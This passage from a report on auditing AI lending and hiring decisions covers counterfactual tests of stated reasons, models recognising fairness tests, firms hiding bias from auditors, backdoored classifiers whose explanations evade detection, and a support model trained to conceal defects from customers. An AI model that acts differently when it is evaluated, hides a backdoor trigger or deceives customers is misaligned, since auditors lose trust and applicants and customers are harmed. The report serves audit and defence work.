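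A large effect on one applicant is easier to detect. If the model approved her in 10% of runs as filed and in 90% with the other affiliation, twenty runs of each version would normally show the difference. The average effects in the loan experiments were far smaller, although religion could still be decisive for a few applicants. For most applicants, the test can show that religion affects the system's decisions, but not that it was why they were denied a loan.

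### Supplying the fact that the reasons call missing

The reason given for a rejection is often that the applicant lacks something. The most direct test of such a reason is to add what was missing to the application and run the decision again. If the rejected payroll applicant's résumé listed six years' experience instead of four and the model still rejected him, lack of experience was not the only reason for the rejection.

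That result would not prove the reason false, because two separate factors might each be enough to reject him, as with the family whose assets and home each barred it from public housing. If the model did change its decision, an unstated factor could still have contributed to the rejection.

Rastogi tried this test on quiz questions, where the "candidates" were possible answers, each with a short profile. In one example, a model had to decide which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then filled that gap with a sentence from another film's profile that gave a death in 2010. The sentence was untrue of *The Hole in the Wall*.

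Any added sentence might change a model's choice, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length and added both sentences to a film the model had not mentioned.

| Edit | The model's new choice |
|---|---|
| None | *Nootrukku Nooru*, as before |
| Death date added to the rejected film | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| Irrelevant sentence added to the rejected film | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
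| Death date added to the unmentioned film | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Irrelevant sentence added to the unmentioned film | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

The stated reason made a difference in this example, but the results across all the questions were mixed. The next table counts the cases in which the model switched to the rejected candidate only after a sentence giving the missing fact, and the cases in which it switched only after an irrelevant sentence. The *odds ratio* is the first count divided by the second, so 1 would mean that the missing fact had no more effect than an irrelevant sentence.

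| Run | Switched only with the missing fact | Switched only with the irrelevant sentence | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four candidates | 25 | 7 | 3.57 (1.54 to 8.26) |
| Three other models, four candidates | 10 | 6 | 1.67 (0.61 to 4.59) |
| The first three models, six candidates | 32 | 15 | 2.13 (1.16 to 3.94) |

Only the first of these results remained significant after Rastogi corrected for the study's twelve comparisons. The second run did not replicate it, but that run had too few switches to show whether the effect was absent or missed by chance. Even in the first run, the two kinds of sentence led to the same outcome in more than 90% of questions.

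The strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence, so it did not depend on the content of the reasons. In the six-candidate run, the model switched to the candidate with the added sentence in 36 cases only when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate, and in 9 cases only when he added it to the unmentioned one. It may be easy to make the model choose a rejected runner-up with almost any edit. An auditor who added the missing experience to a résumé without also testing an irrelevant addition could mistake this effect for proof that experience mattered.

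The supplied facts also read more smoothly than the irrelevant sentences. In the one-third of questions where the two were closest in fluency, the first run's odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer statistically significant. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

Two practical findings from the study are more certain. About 32% of the models' specific complaints concerned a fact that the profile did contain, and an auditor can catch that kind of error by reading the file. Rastogi also found that in 17.1% of the responses he could check, the program that extracted the models' choices had recorded the option a model had rejected. A model might open with its choice, then discuss the option it had ruled out, and the program would pick up the second name. Uncorrected, this error would have led the study to report six significant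 results instead of four. Rastogi could correct it because he had kept every raw response, but an employer that stores only "reject" or "interview" would have no responses to check.

### Results that depend on the test

The way a question is posed in an audit can also make the result misleading. In an earlier study of charitable aid, Lukk found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking.

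Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. They tested newer models than Arcuschin and colleagues did, used names as the only signal and mostly turned off step-by-step reasoning. Any of these could explain why the two studies' results differ.

Being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places in the ranking. In standardized terms, this was about twice the largest effect of race on the ranking, although the difference could be due to chance. An organization that ranks applicants should therefore record the order in which they were listed and repeat the ranking with that order changed.

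Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false result. When they reworded the instructions, the difference between Black and white applicants appeared to reverse, changing by 0.32 points. But the names were on different applications in that part of the experiment. When the researchers compared identical applications, the change shrank to 0.01 points.

They also planted known disparities in the triage rankings to see whether their method would find them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 places at 0.48, but its estimate for a gap of 0.10 was too imprecise to rule out zero. An auditor who reports finding no bias should state the smallest bias the test could have detected. An audit's result also applies only to the format tested. If a lender's audit used ratings but the lender's daily workflow uses rankings, the audit is weak evidence about the lender's decisions.

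### Systems that behave differently under audit

Models often identify fairness tests as such. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications under names suggesting different races, and the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what such requests were for, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The ties may instead reflect the identical content, since the models also ranked candidates equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. Either way, the most obvious side-by-side test revealed nothing about how the models treat race among applicants with different qualifications. When the researchers varied the qualifications as well, only 2% of the models' unprompted descriptions mentioned a fairness test.

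A company can also deceive an auditor by answering test cases with a fairer model than the one it uses on customers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) simulated this on census data and photographs in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. The simulated companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups.

Under the proposed defence, the auditor collects cases with known correct answers and checks whether the company's answers are suspiciously inaccurate. The auditor must keep those cases secret, because a company that knew them could choose answers that look both fair and accurate. The defence worked well on an easy task, detecting whether a person in a photograph was smiling. On harder tasks, some unfairness stayed hidden even with 5,000 cases. The simulations assumed the worst for the auditor, that the company could recognize every test case and see them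 all before answering. But lending is probably one of the harder tasks, since nobody knows the correct answer for a refused applicant.

An auditor can also use past decisions to check whether a lender has swapped in a fairer model for the audit. Applicants already hold letters showing how the lender decided their cases, and a fairer model would fail to reproduce some of those outcomes. But the lender could reproduce the old decisions and change only its answers to new cases, so the auditor needs a copy of the model that the lender cannot change during the test.

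### Explanations as traces

An auditor can learn from stated reasons without assuming they are faithful. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) studied text classifiers with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model give an answer chosen by an attacker. They asked each model for an answer and a short explanation, then measured how closely the explanation's wording matched the input. A poor match suggested that something outside the visible evidence had produced the answer.

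This check stopped nearly all the attacks in most tests, with false alarms on at most 3.7% of normal inputs. It failed when the attacker also trained the model to write explanations that matched the input. Even with false alarms allowed on 10% of normal inputs, 69% to 92% of those attacks got through. Asking the model further questions reduced this to between 46% and 63%.

Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates". They distinguish whether an explanation is grounded in the input, whether it supports the answer, and whether it caused the answer. Their checks gave strong evidence about grounding and partial evidence about support, but could not establish cause. The invented lender's sentence would pass the first two tests, because the 41% ratio is in the file and supports a refusal.

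### Reading a model's internal activity

If written reasons can leave out the cause of a decision, an investigator might look for it in the model's activations. This may be increasingly necessary, because more of a model's reasoning may now take place without appearing in its text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason why the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings has shifted towards research with near-term safety uses. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

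Another reason is the growing need to investigate a model after something goes wrong, which often means finding out "what contextual factors drove its decisions". An applicant disputing a refusal wants to know the same thing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team had already moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards practical problems.

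*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a model's activations into readable text. One model is trained to describe an activation in words, and a second is trained to rebuild the activation from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must carry. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this, and other methods supported those findings. The descriptions can also reveal traits that a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation.

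For a loan record, such a description would give an investigator something to test. A model may infer an applicant's gender from her name without using it in the decision. The investigator would still have to change that internal representation and see whether the decision changes, as Karvonen and Marks did with résumés. The descriptions also need checking, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful wording. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

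A lender that runs its own model can prepare for better tools at little expense by keeping the exact text and the same version of the model. It can recompute the activations from these later, so it doesn't need to store them.

### Training for more informative reasoning

Developers could also train models to write reasoning that reveals more about what they will do. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, had a model answer each prompt several times and rewarded reasoning that made its own output easier to predict. If *x* is the prompt, *z* the reasoning and *o* the output, the reward is

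[log *p*(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log(average of *p*(*o* | *x*, *z*′))] / length of *o*,

where the average covers all the reasoning texts *z*′ that the model wrote for the same prompt. The reward is high when an output is likely after its own reasoning but unlikely after the others. A further constraint discourages the model from giving familiar words a private meaning.

One test began with a customer-support model that earlier training had taught to conceal product defects. It denied a defect in 55.6% of the cases where there was one, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught 39.5% of those denials. After the new training, the model denied defects in 24.5% of cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

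The evidence that the reasoning also had more influence on the answer is weaker. In a test on ethical dilemmas where the prompt hinted at one answer, the share of reasoning texts with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 24% to 32%. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the texts more than doubled in length.

This training might not expose the invented lender's use of postcodes. The reward measures what the reasoning adds to the prompt, and the postcode is already in the prompt. If the postcode led the model to give an applicant the same one-word refusal in every run, the reward would be zero whether or not the reasoning mentioned it. Anwar and colleagues accept that reasoning can help a monitor even if it doesn't fully explain what caused the output.

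A lender could already keep the full reasoning text for each decision and record how often a monitor catches planted violations in the version of the model that made it. The lender would have to measure that rate on loan applications, including some where the postcode changes the outcome, because Anwar and colleagues tested their method only in controlled experiments on other tasks.
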